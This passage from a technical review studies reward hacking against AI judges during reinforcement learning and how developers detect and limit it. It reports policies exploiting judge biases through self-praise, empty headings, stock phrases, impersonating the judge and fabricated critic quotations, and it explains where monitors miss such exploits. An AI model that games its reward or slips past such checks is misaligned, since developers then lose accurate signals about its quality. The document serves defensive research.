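The format may have spread slowly because it was hard for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. This is only one difficult feature, but *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports something similar for models that could find the correct answer hidden in the prompt. The models took longer to exploit the hidden answer when working it out required more reasoning steps, but all of them eventually reached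 nearly the maximum reward.

The self-praise bias, which the policy exploited late, did more damage than the two biases it exploited early. On HealthBench, the policy scored 36.1 when trained with the self-praise bias, about 44 with the two early ones, and 47.4 with no added bias. Self-praise also caused the largest drop on the instruction-following test.

In the remaining two runs, the policy did not exploit the bias toward a friendly tone on instruction following or the bias toward the three-part format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find the bonus in time. On medical questions, however, the policy exploited friendly tone sooner than any other bias, so how quickly a policy finds a bias depends on the task as well as the judge.

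### What the starting policy can't reveal

According to both studies, policies are slow to exploit features they rarely produce. In the planted-bias runs, the second judge was designed to give the bonus whenever the feature appeared, so exposure would depend almost entirely on how often the policy produced it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often policies produced the features at the start of training, and differences in that frequency might explain some of what they attribute to the odds ratio.

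The odds ratio doesn't help with the patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted, because an answer consisting of "{" is never correct. It matters for features that good answers can also have. If training makes such a feature more common for legitimate reasons, its exposure at step 0 will underestimate the risk.

Starting rates are also less useful for comparing training runs than for comparing patterns within one run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which policies could exploit loopholes in programming tests. Policies that exploited the tests more often before training did not always reach a 50% exploit rate sooner. The order of the prompts, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and chance all affected the timing. Even with identical settings, predicting the median onset of five real runs from five others gave an average error of 24%.

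Simulating how each type of answer spreads from prompt to prompt gave closer predictions, with an average error of 11%. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter one. Prompt orders chosen with its help delayed the onset of exploitation by 97% on average compared with four simpler orders. Starting with the easiest prompts led to early exploitation, possibly because that order ends with the hard prompts, which have few correct answers to compete with the exploits. The runs were graded by fixed tests rather than AI judges, so the simulator might not work as well for a judge's errors, which are less clear-cut.

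None of these methods covers a strategy that the starting policy never uses. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensities from 4,000 answers, so a pattern that appears in none of them could still have a true rate as high as 0.075%. More samples would lower this limit, but they might not help with a strategy that develops in stages. For example, the elaborate refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge appeared only late in training, and a sample from the starting policy would probably not have contained any.

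Natural exploitation can also be hard to produce for study. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit programming tests very slowly, if at all, unless researchers told them to look for exploits. But some policies do find loopholes without planted examples, as in the runs that collapsed into empty answers. The low rates of natural exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy may therefore not apply to other policies.

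In a later project, EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of exploits too rare to sample directly. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The early estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. One reason was that the added text described a plan, whereas early exploits mostly looked accidental, with no sign of a plan in the model's reasoning.

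The trend in the estimates was more useful, and separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. But this was an easy test, because it mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models fine-tuned on unrelated data, and it involved no reinforcement learning. The method also needs examples of each exploit in advance, so a developer can't use it to predict one that nobody has thought of.

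## How can one tell whether a judge is still holding up?

Exposure can only rank patterns that somebody has already listed, so developers also need ways to notice failures nobody predicted. The simplest precaution is to measure each candidate judge's accuracy on a fixed test set and train with the most accurate one.

### Does accuracy on a test set predict what happens in training?

The early evidence comes from reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policies trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Its scores predicted performance in best-of-$n$ sampling better than in reinforcement learning, where the results also depended on the training set-up.

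One likely reason is that benchmarks mostly contain answers from models other than the policy being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this can make their accuracy figures misleading. A test closer to the intended use may predict policy quality better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks.

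A benchmark could instead measure how easily a policy can exploit each judge. Kim (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommends using this measure to help design benchmarks, but not as the end goal. A judge that gives every answer the same score can't be exploited, but it gives the policy nothing to learn from.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared test accuracy with training results for five judges. Four were probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The fifth wrote out its verdicts, as AI judges usually do. GPT-4o supplied the test labels and graded the trained policies, which all scored 0.232 before training.

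| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The judge with the highest agreement trained the worst policy. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.5, though five judges are too few for that number to mean much. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave so many answers extreme rewards that GRPO had few differences to learn from.

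Stability might be worth testing alongside accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues compared judging formats, training on ratings often produced better policies than training on true/false verdicts, though the ratings were not consistently more accurate. The ratings were more stable in seven of eight settings, both across repeat runs and under instructions to be stricter or more lenient.

A judge can also grade the policy's own answers very accurately and still be easy to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, six judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) between 0.93 and 0.99 on such answers. Policies later exploited several of these judges, using patterns that had been too rare at first to affect the average. Accuracy had an AUC of 0.379 for predicting which patterns a policy would exploit, which is worse than guessing. The test covered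 four judges, and a single accuracy figure per judge can't distinguish between patterns in the same run, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

Testing a judge on the starting policy's answers can still rule out a bad one. Mahmoud and colleagues did this before training and found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Their policies also exploited GPT-4o-mini more than gpt-oss-120b.

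### How quickly does a judge go out of date?

A judge's accuracy can fall even when nobody trains a policy against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition problems. They then tested the judges on answers from mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and a wrong answer from the same model.

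All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges fine-tuned on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them.

The stronger models' pairs may have come from harder problems, since a pair requires the model to get the problem wrong at least once. But difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop in performance. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers did worse on the weaker models' answers, which should have been easier. Judges therefore seem to do worse on unfamiliar answers, whether they come from stronger or weaker models.

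New questions often reduced accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge was less accurate on questions it had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. A developer who validates a fine-tuned judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy, even if the answers are new.

### Gold labels on fresh answers

The most direct check is to sample answers from the current checkpoint, obtain gold labels for them, and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. This can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, including ones that other judges share. A small sample can miss rare patterns, and the check is only as reliable as the labels.

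Agnihotri and Kapoor could do this for every answer because they had an answer key. They measured calibration, which is whether answers with a reward of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into ten bins by reward and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar r_b - a_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers are in bin $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their average reward and $a_b$ is the share that are correct.

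The researchers' calibrated judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 over 25,600 answers from the policy in training. A judge that was built on the same 27B model and took its reward from next-word probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. Both judges had been calibrated on other models' answers and then frozen, so the first judge's calibration carried over better to a changing policy. However, the researchers' own company built that judge, and each result comes from one run.

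A low ECE isn't enough. If 30% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.30 has an ECE of 0 but is useless for training. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also checked how well the judges ranked answers within each group. When only one of eight answers was correct, the calibrated judge gave it the highest reward 59.3% of the time and the other judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

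Calibration can also fail because the prompts change. In the run on hard problems, the judge became overconfident and the ECE rose to 0.11, with no sign of exploitation. The reliability of a high score also depends on the type of task. Before calibration, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time in programming.

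The choice of which answers to label also matters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average scores hides disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the share of wrong answers among those the judge accepted rose from 21% before training to 62% afterwards. A few dozen labels on accepted answers would be enough to detect a change that large.

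### How many labels does a check need?

Suppose that the judge's false-positive rate is $p_1$ at the start and $p_2$ at a later checkpoint. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of wrong answers needed at each of the two checkpoints is

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.20, the numerator is about 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so $n \approx 200$.

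| Rise in false-positive rate | Wrong answers per checkpoint |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 686 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 199 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 62 |

Only wrong answers count towards these totals, but finding them means labelling right answers too. If the policy gets 70% of its answers right, finding 200 wrong ones takes about 670 labels. A larger sample at the start helps with every later comparison. If the starting rate were known exactly, detecting the rise to 0.20 would take only 86 wrong answers at the later checkpoint.

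The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to contain the same mistakes. If the judge's verdicts on two wrong answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 200 wrong answers in groups of eight carry only as much information as 44 independent ones. Labelling one answer per prompt avoids this loss. For test sets meant to predict how well a policy will train, however, the conference slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommend more answers per prompt rather than more prompts.

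Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. With ten checks, dividing the 5% level by ten keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but raises the number of wrong answers needed per checkpoint from 200 to about 340. The betting test described earlier instead allows a check after every label.

### Combining a few gold labels with many judge scores

Judge scores are cheap and possibly biased, while gold labels are expensive. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. To estimate the policy's true accuracy, the developer averages the judge's verdicts $J$ over a large sample of $N$ answers, then corrects the result with the $n$ answers that also have a gold label $h$:

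$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - J_j)$$

The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it. This works however biased the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample from the same checkpoint and prompts as the other answers.

In the three-kinds example, with 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 gold labels, the judge accepts 36.3% of answers before training. The average correction is −6.3 points, which gives the correct estimate of 30%. The estimate's standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 points for the 200 gold labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 450 gold labels.

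After training, the judge accepts 75.5% of answers, but the policy's true accuracy is still 30%. If the developer reuses the old correction, the estimate is 69.2%, so the policy seems to have more than doubled its accuracy. A new correction from the current checkpoint would average −45.5 points and bring the estimate back to 30%.

The judge's verdicts are also less useful by then. The standard error with a new correction is 3.8 points, larger than with the gold labels alone. Giving the verdicts less weight would avoid this loss, but the remaining benefit would be small. The method therefore saves the most labels while the judge is still accurate.

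The direction of a judge's error can also depend on the problems it grades. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's results, the judge's average reward was about 0.05 too low on the full set of problems and 0.11 too high on the hard ones. Adding 0.05 to every reward to correct the first error would have made the average on the hard problems less accurate.

Li monitored a product using prediction-powered inference. A cheap judge scored every item, and a stronger judge, treated as the gold standard, scored a sample. This detected a simulated fall in quality at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the stronger judge on every item. The fall affected only one topic. When Li pooled all topics, the monitor never detected a mild version of the fall, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of items. Tracking each topic separately made the mild fall detectable. In a training run, it likewise makes sense to track hard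 prompts separately, since a policy may exploit the judge only on those.

### Checks that need no gold labels

A panel of other judges is the most common substitute for gold labels. Comparing scores or tracking the exploitation rate can reveal errors specific to the training judge, but not errors the judges share. Each check of 300 answers took Mahmoud and colleagues' panel at least 900 calls. The training judge's score did not help in deciding when to stop, because it peaked within 25 steps of the final checkpoint in all four runs, including those where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

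Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other judge, the self-internalization gap. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\Big]$$

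Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $K = 10$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $o_{ij}$. It is computed without the rubric in the first term and with it in the second. If the average is −0.85 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.25, so a typical token is about 22% less likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it.

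Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then levelled off or reversed. With gpt-oss-120b, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint. Larger policies showed the same pattern, but each set-up had only one run.

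The gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, developers relying on the gap would have continued training, although the panel preferred the starting model's answers when it graded without the rubric. A policy could also reach a gap of almost exactly zero, the best possible value, by writing the same empty heading with or without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that the answers written with the rubric did not get worse in their runs, and anyone who uses the method should do the same.

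A third option is to have an AI agent read the training logs. Wang and colleagues built one for their runs with planted biases. It received the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus for the planted feature. It compared early answers with late ones and guessed what the policy might be exploiting. It then counted how often that feature occurred and narrowed down when it began to spread.

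The agent found exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimated onset was off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but usually estimated the onset less accurately. A simpler monitor that checked each step separately missed three, probably because self-praise or a friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer.

These tests don't show how early the agent could have raised an alarm, because it could compare the start of a run with the end. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, because all six runs contained exploitation. The planted features were also easy to count. A tidy solution with an arithmetic mistake has no such feature, and the agent might accept it just as the judge did.

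### An audit plan for one run

Suppose a developer trains a policy on medical questions for 1,000 steps with a single rubric judge, and can pay doctors for gold labels. The design below would check for most of the failures described so far.

| What to vary | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoints | Steps 0, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 700 and 1,000 |
| Prompts | The same 1,200 held-out prompts each time, half of them hard for the starting policy |
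| Judges | The training judge, plus three from other model families with no role in training |
| Wordings | The training instructions and one paraphrase, for every judge |
| Gold labels | One random criterion from each of 400 randomly chosen answers, and from 800 at step 0 |

The early checkpoints are close together because some policies in earlier sections began exploiting their judge within 20 steps, and the late ones are included because others took hundreds. If each judge checks a whole rubric in one call, the design takes 76,800 calls. These would cost about $120 at the $0.00156 per call that Li measured for a strong judge, though long answers and rubrics could multiply that several times. The 3,600 gold labels would cost far more. If doctors reject at least half of the criteria they see, 400 labels will include the 200 failures needed to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from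 0.10 to 0.20.

The doctors should not know which checkpoint an answer came from or what the judges decided. The policy must not have access to the labels. Wahi describes agents with file access that found earlier evaluation results in their workspace.

The main reason to stop would be a rise in the training judge's false-positive rate that a second test confirms. The first test compares the current rate with the rate in half of the labels from step 0. If the rise is significant, the doctors label another 400 answers from the same checkpoint, and the second test compares the rate in those with the rate in the other half. Training stops if both tests find a rise, unless the gold labels show that the answers have clearly improved since the previous check, because the false-positive rate can rise while the policy is still getting better.

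If the judge's error rate never changes, this rule will wrongly stop at most 0.4% of runs over the seven checks. The chance that both tests trigger at any one checkpoint is 64% if the error rate rises to 0.20 and more than 99% if it rises to 0.30.

Two other results should stop the run:

- **A degenerate pattern spreads.** Every ten steps, a program checks 200 answers for empty headings, single symbols and similar patterns. Training stops if the judge accepts such answers and their share of the sample has risen by five percentage points at two checks in a row. This is the rule that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used to define exploitation.
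- **Doctors prefer the old answers.** From step 200 onwards, doctors compare 100 pairs of answers from the starting policy and the current one, without the rubric. Training stops if they prefer the starting policy's answer in at least 64 pairs, which has a probability of less than 1% if the two are equally good. This can catch a policy that satisfies the rubric but writes worse answers.

Warnings from the other judges, the self-internalization gap and the log-reading agent aren't enough reason to stop training, because none of them has a known false-alarm rate. They should prompt the developer to collect the next batch of gold labels early. Comparing the training judge's scores under the original and paraphrased instructions can help find the cause. If the score has risen much more under the original wording, the policy has probably learned something specific to that wording. If it has risen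 equally under both but the other judges' scores haven't risen, the cause is more likely a blind spot in the judge model itself.

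## What keeps a judge reliable for longer?

Stopping a run limits the damage but leaves the judge's blind spots in place, so the policy can exploit them again in the next run. Some remedies improve the judge, for example by giving it more room to reason, varying its instructions or having it write its own answer first. Others limit how far the policy moves, combine several judges, update the judge or rubric during training, or give the judge more information.

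### Limiting the policy's movement

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, whose answers the judge can presumably grade well. If a pattern makes up a share $p$ of the reference model's answers to a prompt, a policy that switches to it completely incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. For a pattern that starts at 1 in 1,000, with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.69, so the switch improves the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that. But the penalty is the same for a correct solution that starts at 1 in 1,000. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, because it doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

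Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, and none stopped the policy from exploiting the 14B judge that had no reasoning step. One reason may be that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward but leaves the penalty unchanged.

A KL penalty did help in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The judge was a 1.5B model that saw the correct answers to GSM8K problems and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, but a penalty on the size of the gradient gave better final accuracy. The gradient penalty steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the policy changes slightly. However, the paper warns that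 it could cause reward hacking with some flawed rewards.

These results may differ because the KL penalty is much larger for invented HTML tags, which are extremely unlikely under the starting policy, than for a confident tone or a longer answer.

Early stopping has a similar limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the policy as its own judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the answer key. In longer runs, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with stock phrases, such as claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping in time avoids the collapse but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Knowing when to stop also requires gold labels.

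*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a warning sign for when to stop training early, based on the reward model's internal representation of the answers. It also uses this representation in an alternative to the KL penalty that leaves the policy more freedom. Both methods require a specially trained reward model, so a developer can't apply them to a judge that only returns text.

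### Combining judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula. If each of $J$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of the average score is $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

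is the number of independent judges that would do equally well. For a positive $\rho$, it can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges the developer adds.

On fixed data, panels of AI judges have been equivalent to far fewer independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed fully explained the errors they shared.

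Mixing model families helps, but even a large mixed panel is worth only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, three judges from one family would be worth 1.5 independent judges, and three from different families would be worth 1.8. For 21 judges, the figures would be 1.8 and 2.7. The study's own panel of 21 set-ups, which included both same-family and different-family pairs, was worth about 2.6.

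Optimisation can cancel this gain. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a developer picks the best-scoring of $K$ answers, the panel overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from a constant offset. The term $v$ measures the spread of the panel's average error, and the proof assumes that large errors are rare. With the nine-judge correlation above, the bound is about the same when the panel scores 150 answers as when a single judge scores ten.

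Adding judges to an ensemble reduces their individual errors but not a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of judges grows without limit, the resulting policy approaches the best possible one if the judges' errors average out to zero, or the one their bias favours if they share a bias.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had with one judge. The policy again learned to use stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

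A shared error can also make judges reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies on short factual questions. A policy earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At the default threshold, judges could accept so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 13% to 45% of the correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire.

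After 120 steps with one of these judges, Llama 3.1 8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused ones right, so it hadn't forgotten them. The training set had only 12 such questions that the policy could answer, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. In another experiment, with a less strict grader, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

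A majority vote of five judges didn't help. With it, the two policies lost 85% and 95% of these capitals, because the judges mostly rejected the same answers. Every run used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2.

Yue and Vance had more success without a judge. They rewarded the policy for giving the answer that most of its samples gave before training, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. On new questions, this did about as well as training on the answer key, and the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states. The method suits short answers that a program can compare, and it can't correct a mistake that the policy makes consistently.

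### Updating the judge or the rubric

Since the policy's answers keep changing, a developer can retrain the judge on recent ones. This works best if the new labels come from people or an answer key. Fixing a single known loophole may gain little time, because the policy can soon move on to another, as it did in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*

Updating a judge without outside labels is riskier. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as its own judge, so every update to the policy also updated the judge. The results were about the same as with a frozen copy, and the late collapse still happened. Wang and colleagues also describe adversarial methods, which train the reward model to resist the current policy's answers.

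An updated rubric can also cover qualities that nobody thought of at the start. For example, a developer who noticed that medical answers were getting longer and contained more false claims could add criteria against both. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) automates a version of this with an adversarial critic. For each answer, the critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, such as a fact that may be wrong, and an external validator checks whether the answer meets it. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; if it passes, the rewards are reversed. The critic and the policy both learn during training, so the critic can adapt as the policy's weaknesses change.

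Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies, with Qwen3-8B as both policy and critic. FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that are correct according to Wikipedia.

| Training method | FactScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Validator calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every fact | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 439,000 |
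| Adversarial critic | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 77,000 |

The critic's main advantage over checking every fact is that it needed less than a fifth as many checks to produce biographies of similar accuracy. The test covered 50 people. FactScore was both the validator in training and the final measure, so any FactScore errors that the policy had learned to exploit would not show up in the results. On tasks without a reliable validator, a developer would need to use another AI judge as the validator, and the policy could exploit that judge instead.

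### Scores from different steps

Once the judge or critic changes during training, its earlier and later scores are no longer on the same scale. A flat reward curve could then mean that nothing has changed, or that both the policy and the critic have improved.

Suppose that 60% of the policy's answers contain an error at step 100, and the critic finds half of those errors. The policy's average reward is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. By step 500, only 40% of answers contain an error, but the critic now finds three quarters of them, so the reward is still 0.70. Testing each critic on both sets of answers reveals the progress, assuming that each finds the same share of errors in either set:

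| | Answers from step 100 | Answers from step 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic from step 100 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Critic from step 500 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Each row shows that the policy has improved, and each column shows that the critic has. Re-scoring a fixed set of labelled anchors likewise shows whether a retrained judge has improved.

Kenton and colleagues used this kind of cross-play in their debate experiment, pairing the policy at each checkpoint with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run. The policy kept improving for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, which the reward alone couldn't have shown.

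### Giving the judge more information

A judge that sees the correct answer doesn't have to rely as much on the policy's explanation. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, the late collapse disappeared, and when they showed it on 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

It's surprising that 1% was nearly enough, and the form of the reward may partly explain it. The reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer was correct, and the training did not divide it by the group's standard deviation. If a fooled judge gives two wrong answers probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, their rewards differ by only 0.009. A judge given the correct answer might assign 99% to a right answer and 1% to a wrong one, and those rewards differ by 4.6, about 500 times as much. A few prompts with known answers could therefore outweigh all the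 others. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove most of this effect, so it might need more labels.

### Debate

In debate training, a second model attacks the answer before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics with the policy and the frozen, weaker judge described earlier. The same policy acted as both solver and critic, first writing a solution and then a short critique of it. The judge saw both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. After training, the developers keep only the solver's first response.

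With debate, accuracy on validation problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, while without debate it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The higher peak closed about 45% of the gap to the policy trained on the answer key, which reached 77.3%. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the answer key for much longer, and late in training the solver no longer impersonated the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

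Some of the delay in exploitation may be due to slower training, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training wouldn't easily explain the higher peak or the change in the solver's behaviour, so debate probably helped.

The benefit depended on several conditions:

- **Short critiques.** Without a word limit, the critic won on almost all prompts by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle error.
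- **A critic that learns.** Preliminary runs with frozen critics, or with draws allowed, did no better than training without a critic.
- **Enough rounds for a weak judge.** With the weakened judge described earlier, one critique helped less, but letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

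Two other format changes failed. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it graded one. Requiring numbered steps led to a lower peak and a rapid decline.

Debate also held up when the solver was told to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might not stop so easily.

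The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. It pointed out skipped steps and unsupported claims, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When the judge was weakened, the critic also made up quotations from the solution. In a separate experiment, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on gold labels, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may therefore limit what debate can achieve even when the critic can tell whether a solution is right.

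Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because the policy in that study had already mastered most of its easier problems and the researchers had restricted its reasoning to compensate.

The results in the Google DeepMind study all come from problems with a definite final answer. A judge can check a critic's claim that a step in a proof is wrong more easily than it can check a persuasive objection to a short story. The policy and judge were also related models, so the solver, critic and judge may all miss the same errors.

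### How the remedies compare

To correct an error that all the judges share, a developer needs information from outside them, such as gold labels, an external validator or, for short factual answers, the policy's own samples.

| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Main cost | Tested in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty or early stopping | None directly; limits how far the policy exploits any of them | Can also limit real improvement; timing a stop takes gold labels | Yes, with mixed results |
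| Several judges | Noise and biases specific to one judge | Another set of calls for each judge | Yes, but shared errors remained; the figures on mixed families come from fixed data |
| The policy's own majority answer | Judges' biases, including shared ones | Extra samples; works only for short answers | Yes, on factual questions |
| Retrained judge | One judge's bias; shared bias if the labels come from outside | Fresh labels; scores from different steps aren't comparable | Yes, mainly with reward models |
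| Adversarial critic with a validator | Rubric omissions; shared bias if the validator is independent | A second model to train and a reliable validator | Yes, on biographies and programming |
| Correct answers for some prompts | One judge's bias and shared bias | Labels for 1% to 10% of prompts | Yes, on GSM8K |
| Debate | One judge's bias; shared bias only where the critic finds the error | Slower training, a critique for each answer and careful limits on length | Yes, on competition mathematics |
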